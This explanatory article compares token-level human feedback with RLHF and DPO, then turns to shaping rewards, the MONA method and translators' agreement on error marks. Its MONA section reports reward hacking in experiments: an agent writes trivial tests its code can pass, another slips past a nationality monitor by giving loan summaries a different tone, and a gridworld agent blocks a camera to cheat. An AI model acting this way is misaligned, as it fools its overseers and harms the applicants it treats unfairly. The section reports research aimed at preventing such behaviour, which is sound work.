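# Token-level human feedback and when language models need reinforcement learning

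## How human judgments are used in training, and the proposal to label tokens instead

Token-level human feedback is a way of training a language model on people's judgments of individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model writes one at a time. Annotators mark individual tokens as good or bad. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two complete answers and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their picks. Reinforcement learning (RL) then adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the second model.

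In *on learning to summarize*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) asked whether developers needed to collect judgments of whole answers. If people can mark the bad words, a developer could train on those marks directly, without reinforcement learning. This argument assumes that people can mark words reliably and that training on the marks can achieve what developers now use reinforcement learning for. Neither assumption is obviously true, and evaluating them requires knowing what ordinary training does with a text and what the human-feedback procedure adds.

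### Tokens and likelihood training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Likelihood training takes a text that already exists and adjusts the model to make that text more probable. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

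L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each position in the text adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "Paris, the capital of France" and the model gave "France" a probability of 0.9 after "the capital of", that position adds about 0.1. A probability of 0.01 would add 4.6. The method is so efficient largely because every position supplies its own target.

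Developers use this loss first for pretraining on huge collections of general text, and then often for supervised fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples of the task they care about. Gwern's *GPT 2 preference learning*, an essay on training a model to compose music, describes likelihood training as a kind of imitation learning, because the model copies what people wrote whether or not anyone likes the result.

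The loss also depends only on the probability the model gave to the token in the text, not on how the rest of the probability was spread over other tokens. Suppose a human summary has the word "big", and the model gave "big" 0.3 and "large" 0.6. The loss at that position is 1.2. If the summary has "France", and the model gave "France" 0.3 and "Canada" 0.6, the loss is again 1.2, although a reader would not mind "large" in place of "big" but would object to "Canada" in place of "France".

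### The 2020 summarization pipeline

OpenAI's 2020 paper "Learning to summarize from human feedback" prompted nostalgebraist's post. The task was to summarize posts from Reddit, where many authors add a short summary labeled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). OpenAI's researchers used these summaries as references and fine-tuned a pretrained model on them with the likelihood loss before they introduced human judgments.

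**Collecting comparisons.** The researchers generated several summaries of each Reddit post with their models, and annotators judged which were better. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented in the forum thread *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), noted how much effort went into these judgments. OpenAI hired a few contractors at a flat hourly rate, where others would have used an online crowd, and worked to align the contractors' judgments with those of its researchers.

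In *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book, the researcher Nathan Lambert explains why people are asked for comparisons: "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer." Lambert's examples are which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder. People can often answer such questions without being able to state a rule.

**Fitting a reward model.** The researchers then took a copy of the language model and trained it to output a single number for a whole summary. This copy is the reward model. The link between its numbers and the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the number that summary y of post x receives. The probability that an annotator prefers summary A to summary B is then

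P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices the annotators made become probable under this formula. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

**Reinforcement learning with a penalty.** In the last step the fine-tuned language model becomes a policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing the next action. Here the action is the next token. The policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its expected score. The quantity it maximizes is

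r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the policy under training, π₀ is the fine-tuned model from which it started, and β is a weight that the developers choose. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A summary that the new policy writes ten times as often as the old one did loses 2.3β from its reward. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. With a very low weight on it, as Shah pointed out in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, the policy overfits to the reward model and its summaries turn bad.

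The algorithm also needs a value model, which estimates partway through a summary what the finished summary will score. OpenAI's researchers found that a value model with its own parameters worked better than one that shared them with the policy. Training therefore involves four language models: the policy, the value model, the reward model and a frozen copy of the starting policy.

According to OpenAI's announcement of the research, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, evaluators compared each model's summary with the human-written one. They preferred the full pipeline's summaries both to the references and to the output of much larger models trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The policy also did well on news articles without special training on them. Shah cautioned that the Reddit references vary in quality, so beating them does not make a model better than a capable human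 writer.

### Why a score for a whole text does not fit the token loss

A reward model gives a whole summary of, say, twenty words a single score, such as 1.4. The likelihood loss requires a particular token at each position whose probability should rise, and the score does not indicate which token that is.

Calculus offers no easy way around this. Between the policy's probabilities and the reward model stands a random draw of discrete tokens, and a tiny change in a probability will usually leave the drawn text exactly as it was, so there is no ordinary gradient to follow back from score to policy. (One commenter under nostalgebraist's post did urge people to climb the reward model's gradient directly. Another reply observed that researchers at CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, had occasionally discussed the idea, but that nobody seemed to have carried it through.)

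Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to turn a score for a whole text into changes to individual token probabilities. The policy writes many summaries, and the algorithm makes the tokens in the better ones more probable and the tokens in the worse ones less probable. In the simplest version, every token in a text gets the same credit or blame. If "Paris, the capital of Canada, lies on the Seine" scores badly, the algorithm penalizes "Paris" and "Seine" as much as "Canada". It needs many samples, some with "Canada" and some with "France", to isolate "Canada" as the mistake. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and the value model is meant to speed it up. As nostalgebraist observed, the policy's task also changes from choosing the correct next word to choosing the word that gives the best expected score once all the later words are in place.

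Since 2023 developers have had another way to use judgments of whole texts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the preference pairs themselves, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It exploits a fact about the penalized objective above, whose best possible policy gives each text a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solved for the reward, this says that r equals β log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the extra term cancels, because both texts answer the same prompt. For a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻ the loss is

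L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The log-probability of a text is just the sum over its tokens, so ordinary gradient descent can handle this loss. The label still covers the whole text, though. The loss pushes down on every token of the rejected answer, harmless ones included, except where the two answers open with the same words.

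### The objection

DPO did not exist when nostalgebraist wrote the post, and the choice then seemed to be between likelihood training and the full pipeline. The post began as a comment in the *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* thread on LessWrong, a forum where AI is a major topic. There nostalgebraist separated two ideas that OpenAI tended to blur in its discussion. The first is to collect people's preferences between samples and tune the model toward them. The second is a technique for making a model maximize any score defined on whole texts. This technique is not specific to human preferences, and good results from combining the two ideas do not show how much each contributed.

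In the longer post, nostalgebraist turns this into an objection, arguing that the pipeline makes most sense if people cannot make the relevant judgments about individual tokens. If they can, "you can just skip the RL", have people label tokens as good or bad, and train on likelihood. The existing route looks roundabout by comparison. People judge whole texts, one model learns their preferences about texts, and a second model then learns from the first which tokens are good.

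nostalgebraist sketched two ways of collecting the judgments. Annotators could select the faulty tokens in a finished text, much as they highlight the names of people and places when they prepare data for named-entity recognition, a standard language-processing task. Or an interface could unroll the text token by token in front of a user, who would steer the sampling whenever it went wrong.

The main example, which comes from the comments, is an annotator who wants to improve a model's nonfiction and sees "Paris, the capital of Canada". nostalgebraist wrote that this person wants the token "Canada" to be less probable in this context. That is already a preference about next-token probabilities, which are what likelihood training adjusts. If the annotator instead gives a single judgment of the whole text, they have to hope that the later models will recover this preference from it.

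The "Canada" example is well chosen, and it favours the argument because there is a right answer, the error occupies one token, and a reader can spot it from the preceding words alone. Lambert's cases, a clearer explanation or a kinder tone, have none of these features to the same degree. How widely the argument applies therefore depends on how much of what people dislike in model output resembles this example.

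The post also argues more generally that if good text required reinforcement learning, OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 would never have worked, since nostalgebraist notes that they were produced by likelihood training alone. This counts against the view that a model trained on next tokens cannot plan a coherent text. It does not show that likelihood training can satisfy annotators with particular preferences, and in OpenAI's experiment the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning did worse than the one trained with the full pipeline.

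In a fair reply, nostalgebraist pointed out that the supervised model had learned from Reddit summaries, and people rated its output about as highly as those summaries. The final model had learned from the annotators' preferences, and they liked its output better. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, the same people had supplied the training judgments and the final ratings. Because the two models differed in both data and training method, we can't tell from the result which difference mattered. The missing experiment is to train a model on the same annotations with a supervised method and compare it with the one trained by reinforcement learning.

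Gwern had tried OpenAI's 2019 method on tunes in a text notation called ABC, and nostalgebraist cited this as a report that the reinforcement learning was frustrating and unstable. Gwern replied under the post and blamed the reward model instead, saying it had probably had too little data to learn the subtle qualities its one annotator wanted. Gwern also pointed out that the 2019 method already included a KL penalty, so something else must explain the better results of 2020, such as more or better labels or larger models. If Gwern is right, the quality of the judgments, and of the model that predicts them, could matter more than the reinforcement learning algorithm.

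### OpenAI's reasons for leaving likelihood training

OpenAI's researchers gave three reasons for wanting an alternative to likelihood training on human-written text. nostalgebraist agreed that all three describe actual or possible problems with the usual method, but did not see how they led to this particular remedy.

One reason was that, as described above, the loss does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms. To nostalgebraist, marking tokens looked most feasible here. If the harm is concentrated in a few tokens, an annotator can select them, and the model does not have to learn that the problem was local. This is the strongest of the replies, provided that annotators agree on which tokens to select.

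OpenAI's researchers also objected that likelihood training pushes a model to put probability on everything in its training set, including poor examples. nostalgebraist answered that low-quality data is just as much a problem for preference learning, and pointed to all the work OpenAI had done to deal with it. That is true of careless labels, but an annotator can recognize the better of two summaries without being able to write either, so training on comparisons can make a model better than the people whose text it imitated. Labeling tokens would have the same advantage, since spotting an error is also easier than writing a good summary. The objection does apply to plain imitation, but nostalgebraist was not proposing that.

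The remaining reason was distributional shift. During likelihood training, a model continues text that a person wrote. In use, it continues its own text, and an early mistake can lead it to produce passages unlike the text it was trained on. The researchers added that more sophisticated sampling can improve quality but cause problems such as repetition. nostalgebraist replied that any method that fine-tunes a model on its own samples can address the shift, and that annotators can label tokens in those samples.

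This is correct in principle, but the model's samples change as it trains, so labels on older samples may describe errors it no longer makes. A reward model can keep scoring new samples without human involvement. nostalgebraist remarked that having a model that is much faster to query than people explained how OpenAI got reinforcement learning to work with human data in the first place. A scheme without a reward model needs another fast source of feedback, or it must work with fewer and older labels.

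### Is it still reinforcement learning?

A commenter on the post asked whether the proposal was as different from OpenAI's method as it sounded, since it might still need a model to convert people's preferences over tokens into likelihoods. If it did, the commenter thought it looked like OpenAI's architecture with a horizon of one. The horizon is the number of later steps whose consequences the algorithm counts when judging an action. The commenter suggested that the alternative to such a model was some fixed rule for turning the labels into something a training algorithm can use.

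nostalgebraist wanted a fixed rule. The final model will sample one token at a time anyway, and the faults people have in mind often seem to be in specific tokens that a reader can identify from the preceding context. More than one loss could be used with these labels. The obvious one raises the log-probability of tokens marked good and lowers that of tokens marked bad, though nostalgebraist allowed that similar losses might behave better in training.

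There is reason to expect that they would, because log p falls without limit as the probability p of a bad token approaches zero. The obvious rule therefore keeps rewarding the model for suppressing a token it has already nearly ruled out. The unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), avoids this because it shrinks to zero as p does. Neither rule specifies which tokens should gain the lost probability, so lowering the probability of "Canada" can raise that of "Spain" as easily as that of "France".

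The two took longer to understand each other's views on the horizon. nostalgebraist accepted that some versions of the proposal would look like reinforcement learning with a horizon of one, using the annotations as rewards and adding a KL penalty, but argued that OpenAI's setup had no horizon in the same sense because the only reward comes at the end of the text. The commenter saw the horizon as a single adjustable number, the count of steps over which the algorithm must assign credit. On this view, changing OpenAI's setup into nostalgebraist's would only require reducing that number from the length of the text to one.

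In his answer, nostalgebraist explains why setting the horizon to one in OpenAI's pipeline would not be enough on its own. The resulting policy would be identical to the starting model until the last token, which the algorithm would treat as responsible for the entire reward. A horizon of one makes sense only if there are rewards for earlier tokens too, which the annotators' marks would supply. The commenter agreed.

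The proposal can formally count as reinforcement learning, but it uses very little of the usual machinery. With a horizon of one, the basic update multiplies the gradient of each sampled token's log-probability by that token's own reward. If the rewards are +1 for good tokens and −1 for bad ones, this is the same rule as raising the likelihood of good tokens and lowering that of bad ones. The annotators have already assigned credit to each token by hand, and no value model is needed because there is no later score to predict.

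*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a submission to the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, starts from the same puzzle as the 2020 paper: the strongest fine-tuning results still come from training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning, although such a complex procedure may seem odd from first principles.

The proposal raises two questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether people can mark the good and bad tokens in a text reliably enough that different annotators' marks would train a model to behave in much the same way. The second is whether training directly on such marks works as well as reinforcement learning. DPO already avoids reinforcement learning without using token marks, and a developer with excellent marks might still get the best results by training a reward model on them and then running reinforcement learning.

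## What a label on a single token can mean

An annotator who marks a token as bad may be making one of two judgments. A local judgment is that the token is wrong given the text before it, as "Canada" is after "Paris, the capital of". A consequential judgment is that the token will probably make the rest of the text worse. For example, a model that opens a proof with "Suppose not" has made no mistake, but if it usually fails at proofs by contradiction, another opening would have been better.

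In *on learning to summarize*, nostalgebraist meant local judgments, and described the errors as tokens that were "just locally bad" and had nothing to do with planning. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to consequences. Token labels can therefore replace it only if local judgments mostly agree with judgments about a token's consequences, or if annotators can judge those consequences themselves.

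An error is "local" here if a reader can see it without knowing what comes next. It doesn't have to be near the text it contradicts, so if the last word of a summary contradicts the first, the error is still local.

### Value, advantage and a choice between two openings

Reinforcement learning has exact terms for the consequences of an action, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, set out how they apply to a language model. The state s is the prompt together with all the tokens so far, and each action a, the next token, leads to exactly one new state. Suppose the model earns a score for the finished text and nothing before that. Then:

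- The value V(s) is the average final score when the policy continues from s.
- The action value Q(s, a) is the average final score when the policy writes a next and then continues as usual. It equals the value of the text with a appended.
- The advantage A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s), the amount by which a beats the policy's average choice at that point.

Suppose a model solving math problems scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that values are chances of success. It starts half its solutions with one token and half with another. Both openings are sound, but the model solves 80% of the problems after the first and 20% after the second. Its value before choosing is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The first opening therefore has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 and the second has −0.3, but a local label gives both zero because both are sound.

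Now suppose the model picks the weak opening and gets the right answer anyway. The opening has an advantage of −0.3. The later tokens raise the chance of success from 0.2 to 1, so their advantages add up to +0.8. The total, +0.5, is the final score minus the 0.5 expected at the outset. The advantages in any text add up in this way, so they solve the credit assignment problem exactly. But an annotator who read this solution would have no reason to mark the opening, because the solution is correct from start to finish and the opening's lower chance of success shows up only across many solutions.

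### How correct labels would replace reinforcement learning

Write J for the policy's expected score. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters:

∇J = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The average runs over texts that the policy itself writes. Likelihood training on a text follows Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ), which is the same sum with every weight equal to 1. So if someone supplied the correct advantage for every token in a fresh sample from the model, a developer could do without the reward model and the value model and run likelihood training with those weights, some of them negative. In theory, this is the best case for token labels. (The equivalence theorems in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* concern a different comparison, between ways of learning from the same preferences.)

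To apply the formula to the two openings, let p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) be the probability of the strong opening, where θ is a single parameter. With respect to θ, the gradient of log p is 1 − p, and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −p. At p = 0.5 the policy gradient is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.3) × (−0.5) = 0.15. Differentiating the success rate 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) directly also gives 0.15. With local labels the gradient is zero, so the model keeps choosing the weak opening half the time.

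As the model trains, the correct labels change. Once it uses the strong opening 90% of the time, its average success rate is 74%, and the advantages become +0.06 and −0.54. Keeping the old labels does little harm at this point, because the gap between them is still 0.6 and the average gradient on fresh samples depends only on the gap. But the model's later abilities can also change. If further training teaches it to solve 90% of problems after the weak opening, that opening becomes the better one, and the old labels favor the wrong opening. A correct consequential label therefore depends on the model as well as the text, so an annotator would have to know what this model tends to do next.

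An annotator can mark a false fact without knowing how the model would continue. Suppose that after "Paris, the capital of" the model writes "France" 95% of the time and "Canada" 5% of the time, and that readers accept 80% of the texts with "France" and none with "Canada". The value is 0.76, and the advantages are +0.04 and −0.76. An annotator who marks "France" +1 and "Canada" −1 gets the signs of the advantages right, though not their sizes. With only these two options, training on the marks shifts probability from "Canada" to "France", as training on the advantages would.

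### Measuring consequences by rerunning the model

When a computer can check the final answer, developers can estimate a token's consequences without asking people. They can stop a solution after any token, have the model finish it many times from there, and count the correct answers.

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search of this kind for "pivotal tokens", which sharply change the probability of a correct answer. The search repeatedly splits a solution to find where that probability changed sharply, so it can miss a drop that a later rise cancels out. The Phi-4 researchers built preference pairs for DPO in which the accepted and rejected answers are single tokens following the same text. If they had used a whole correct solution as the accepted answer, DPO would also have raised the probability of any token in it that had reduced the chance of success, such as the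 weak opening above.

*Cliff Tokens* (2026) covers the harmful half of the same phenomenon. It estimates the success probability at every position from N fresh continuations and calls a token a cliff if the probability drops by more than chance would explain, using a one-sided test at the 95% level. With a success rate near 50% and 64 continuations per position, a drop must exceed about 15 percentage points to count. Detecting a drop of 3 points takes about 1,500 continuations per token. The test easily finds large effects like the 80/20 one, but labeling an answer that goes wrong through many small missteps would take far more continuations.

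This method also needs a way to score every continuation. For an essay or a summary, a person or a reward model has to do the scoring, so the method is no longer as simple as the original proposal.

### Which faults belong to a token

Many of the faults annotators look for are local, such as wrong dates, misspellings, verbs that don't agree with their subjects, and statements that contradict the source document.

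Omissions are the clearest example of a fault that is hard to assign to a token. A summary that leaves out the main point of a post may not contain any bad tokens. The annotator could mark the token that ended the text, or the one where the writer moved on to another subject, but only by comparing the summary with one that doesn't exist. Faults in the order of an argument are similar, since a paragraph may look misplaced only after the reader has reached a later one. The plan of a proof raises the same problem as the 80/20 example, and the annotator may also know which plan is best for a mathematician but not which one the model can carry out.

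No individual token makes a summary too short. A developer could collect labels on the end-of-text token, since the model stops by producing it, but the annotator would still have to judge the whole summary to label that token. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) left annotators to decide how to trade length against coverage, within a limit of 24 to 48 tokens. For the model with 6.7 billion parameters, differences in length explained about a third of the gap in human ratings between training on feedback and supervised learning. The rest of the gap may also have come from qualities of whole texts, so such qualities probably account for at least a third of the improvement.

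### Adding rewards along the way

Reinforcement learning researchers knew long before language models that extra rewards for intermediate steps can go wrong. Klassen's 2016 lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, on a paper of the same name, gives an example with a bicycle. Each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward followed by a step back then earns −1 + 3 − 1 = +1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen notes that this happened in a 1998 experiment, in which a simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters because the designers had rewarded it for moving toward the goal without penalizing it for moving away.

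Token marks can cause the same trouble if an algorithm adds them up over a text. If every good token gets +1, a model can raise its score by padding the text with harmless sentences. If every bad token gets −1 and good ones get nothing, the model does best by stopping as early as possible. A horizon of one removes both incentives, because the algorithm then credits each token only with its own mark.

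Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that is safe at any horizon. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state, and then pays the change in that number at each step:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards, which is 1 for the texts discussed here. On the bicycle, a step back now loses as much reward as the step forward gained. The proof is that adding F to the rewards lowers the optimal action value Q*(s, a) by Φ(s), which is the same for every action available in s, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that other added rewards can make the learned policy suboptimal unless one assumes more about the problem.

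For text, annotators could rate how promising an unfinished draft looks after each token, and the trainer could use the change in this rating, the potential, as a reward. If the potential returns to zero when the text ends, these rewards add up to the same amount for every answer to a given prompt. Bad ratings can then slow learning but can't change which policy is best. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these rewards goes through the same updates as one without them that uses the potential as its initial value estimates.

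The best potential is the optimal value function V*. As Klassen points out, it makes the optimal value of every state zero and learning easy. The reward at each step already includes that step's consequences, so a learner with a horizon of one will find the optimal policy. With a short horizon, the labels must account for the later consequences that the algorithm would otherwise have to work out.

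### The token labels inside a DPO model

DPO starts from judgments of whole texts, but Rafailov and colleagues showed that it also produces a number for every token. For the best policy π* under the reward with a KL penalty,

β log [π*(a | s) / π₀(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is the reward plus a potential-based term with V* as the potential, which makes it an advantage. They proved that such log-ratios can represent every class of token-level rewards consistent with the Bradley-Terry model. The theorem shows that a model can in principle recover preferences over tokens from judgments of whole texts, which is the indirect step nostalgebraist wanted to avoid. How close a trained model gets to the true advantages depends on its data, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many comparisons the model would need.

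V* also differs from the V of the policy gradient in assuming that the best policy, rather than the current one, will write the rest of the text. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) derives V* backward from the end of the text. The value of a finished text is its reward, and the value of an unfinished one is β log Σₐ π₀(a | s) exp(V*(s′)/β), where s′ is s with a appended. With β = 0.1, the strong and weak openings have values of about 0.98 and 0.84, and their labels shrink from ±0.3 to +0.05 and −0.09. They shrink because the best policy has also corrected its later tokens, so it solves nearly every problem after either opening. It still uses the weak opening 20% of the time. Even a consequential label is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which policy will write the rest of the text.

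Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a trained model assigns credit sensibly, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on the Reddit summarization data. In one post, a job applicant had asked for 38,000 to 45,000 and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level position. They altered a correct summary to say that the offer was 250,000 and the position was in management, then computed the log-ratio of each token. The altered tokens stood out, and the others hardly changed. They call this evidence qualitative, and both planted errors are confined to a few tokens. The result suggests that comparisons of whole texts can locate a false fact, but it doesn't test whether they can locate a bad plan.

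They also searched for answers to which the DPO model gave a high total probability. Keeping five candidates at each step raised the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries, by 10 to 15% on 256 test prompts. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, so the token scores were useful but became unreliable when optimized heavily.

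### The safety argument for a short horizon

A short horizon is convenient, and using one loses nothing if the labels contain enough foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that it can also make a system safer. They work at Google DeepMind, and the senior author, Rohin Shah, commented on OpenAI's summarization paper in 2020.

The concern is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. In multi-step reward hacking, the model needs at least two steps to get the high reward. For example, it might tamper with a test in one step and exploit it in the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits the earlier step with the later reward, even if no overseer can tell what the earlier step was for.

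MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the algorithm maximizes only the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without looking at what happened afterward. The model can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer, and it gains nothing by preparing a hack whose reward comes later. If the overseer's estimates equal V*, MONA finds the optimal policy, for the reason given above for potentials. If they equal a human expert's value function, the trained policy does at least as well as that expert.

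A step in MONA is usually a whole turn rather than a token. The two experiments with language models used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each episode had two turns of up to 4,096 tokens. Farquhar and colleagues gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards and changed only whether later rewards were also credited to the first turn.

In one experiment the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, earned a reward if the tests were correct, and then wrote code that had to pass them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. MONA's agent earned less of the measured reward but did better on held-out tests of the real task. (The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good for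 training to improve it.)

In the other experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. An agent that ignores nationality can earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per decision. MONA's agent reached roughly that level, while the ordinary agent exceeded it without triggering the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants' finances in a more negative tone than Welsh applicants'. When the researchers switched only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score dropped sharply and MONA's did not.

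No word in those summaries is wrong, so an annotator marking bad tokens would probably have marked nothing in them. MONA didn't need anyone to catch the code, because it didn't reward a summary for the decision that followed.

The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the MONA researchers' released data. Ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. MONA cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%, but its approval scores came from a perfect overseer, which used a policy that already solved the task properly. When Heath replaced this overseer with a learned one, the best run still had no cheating but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs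 lasted at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, so they mostly show an undertrained agent and can't settle how good a learned overseer could be.

Short horizons reduce performance. In the loan task, MONA gets a reward of 0.4 out of a maximum of 1, which is desirable there because the extra reward came from discrimination. Where the reward is accurate, the same restriction excludes good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, and it doesn't prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as flattering the user.

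One of their results matters for how developers should obtain token labels. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's forecast with the actual result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the episode, and the agent again learned to pass on nationality through tone. Pivotal tokens and cliff tokens get their labels the same way, by letting a model continue and measuring the outcome. This is harmless when the final check is whether a mathematical answer is correct. But when a model can game the final score, labels measured from outcomes will reward the tokens that set up the trick. A human forecast would be less accurate but safer.

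The argument doesn't favor tokens as the unit of judgment, though. *MONA three month later* points out that ordinary RLHF is already much like MONA, since people rate a chatbot's responses one at a time and the model trains on those ratings. Its horizon covers many tokens but only one response. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately. For a short summary, that step is probably the whole summary, and splitting it into tokens would add little safety while making omissions and structure harder to judge.

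## Do translators mark the same errors?

The largest body of human error marks comes from machine translation. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems, and annotators highlight the mistakes in their output. WMT collects these marks to rank the systems, not to train them, but they are close to the labels nostalgebraist had in mind. Translation also suits local judgments because the source text determines most of what the translation should say.

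### Measuring agreement

Suppose Anna and Ben each check a 100-character translation. Anna marks a wrong noun of 10 characters and a clumsy verb of 6. Ben marks one span of 20 characters, covering the same noun and the words around it.

The simplest measure is the overlap rate, the share of one person's marks that overlap a mark by the other. Sharing a single character is often enough to count. Ben's marks overlap one of Anna's two, so the rate is 50% for her marks but 100% for his, since all of his overlap one of hers. An annotator who marks half the text will overlap with almost everyone.

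Character F1 combines the two directions. It is twice the number of characters that both people marked, divided by the sum of the numbers each marked, which here is 2 × 10 / (16 + 20) = 0.56. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) describes a stricter WMT version that gives half credit for a shared character when the annotators disagree about how serious the error is. If Anna called the noun a major error and Ben called it minor, the score would fall to 0.28.

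Neither number corrects for chance agreement. Anna and Ben agree on 84 of the 100 characters, mostly because both left 74 of them unmarked. Two people who marked 16% and 20% of the characters at random would agree on 0.16 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.80 = 70.4% of them on average. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.84 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.46. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

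Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from all annotators' pooled labels. In this example it is also 0.46. Unlike basic kappa, alpha works with more than two annotators and with numerical scores, where a large difference should count more than a small one. Researchers often treat an alpha below 0.667 as too low even for tentative conclusions.

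### Two protocols for marking errors

Most of the evidence comes from two protocols. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator selects each faulty span, rates it major or minor, and assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar. A standard formula then subtracts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. Choosing a category takes some thought. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the core version of MQM has 36 subcategories and the full version about 200.

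*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simpler protocol of the same name, or ESA. ESA keeps the spans and the two severities but drops the categories. After marking the errors, the annotator scores the whole segment, usually a sentence or a paragraph, from 0 to 100.

Under the guidelines for both protocols, annotators can agree about an error and still mark it differently. They only have to mark the word or the rough area of the error. For an omission, they mark a special "missing" tag that follows the translation. One mistake can also produce two marks. In one of the examples, a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" uses the verb for entering data, which makes both the participle and its auxiliary verb wrong. The annotator marked both, but another could reasonably have marked only one.

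### The same annotators two months later

Kocmi and colleagues tried both protocols on English-German texts from WMT's 2023 campaign, with 12 machine translations and one human translation of each source text. Ten experienced MQM annotators used MQM. Two other groups, eight bilingual speakers and ten translators, separately used ESA. The reference was the set of MQM marks that WMT's own annotators had made on the same translations.

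WMT's annotators marked 3.37 errors per segment, more than six times as many as the new MQM group's 0.53, although both groups annotated the same texts under nominally the same protocol. The ESA groups marked 0.45 and 1.00.

After two months the researchers gave the same annotators the same documents again. Only 29% of the errors under MQM overlapped at all with the same person's earlier marks. If the severity also had to match, the figure was 17%, and with the subcategory as well it was 8%. (A caption in the paper attributes these results to ESA, but they include error categories, which only MQM has, and the accompanying text also assigns them to MQM.)

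The overlap between the new MQM group and WMT's annotators was 50%. This was higher than the overlap for one person at two times because WMT's annotators marked so much more that any given mark was far more likely to touch one of theirs, so it isn't evidence of closer agreement. When severity and category also had to match, the overlap between campaigns was 10%, slightly less than the 12% for one person at two times.

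Some of the other overlap figures are heavily inflated. For instance, WMT's marks covered 93% of the ESA marks, but the calculation counts a segment as fully covered if the ESA annotator marked nothing in it, as happened in many segments. The ESA marks covered 29% of WMT's.

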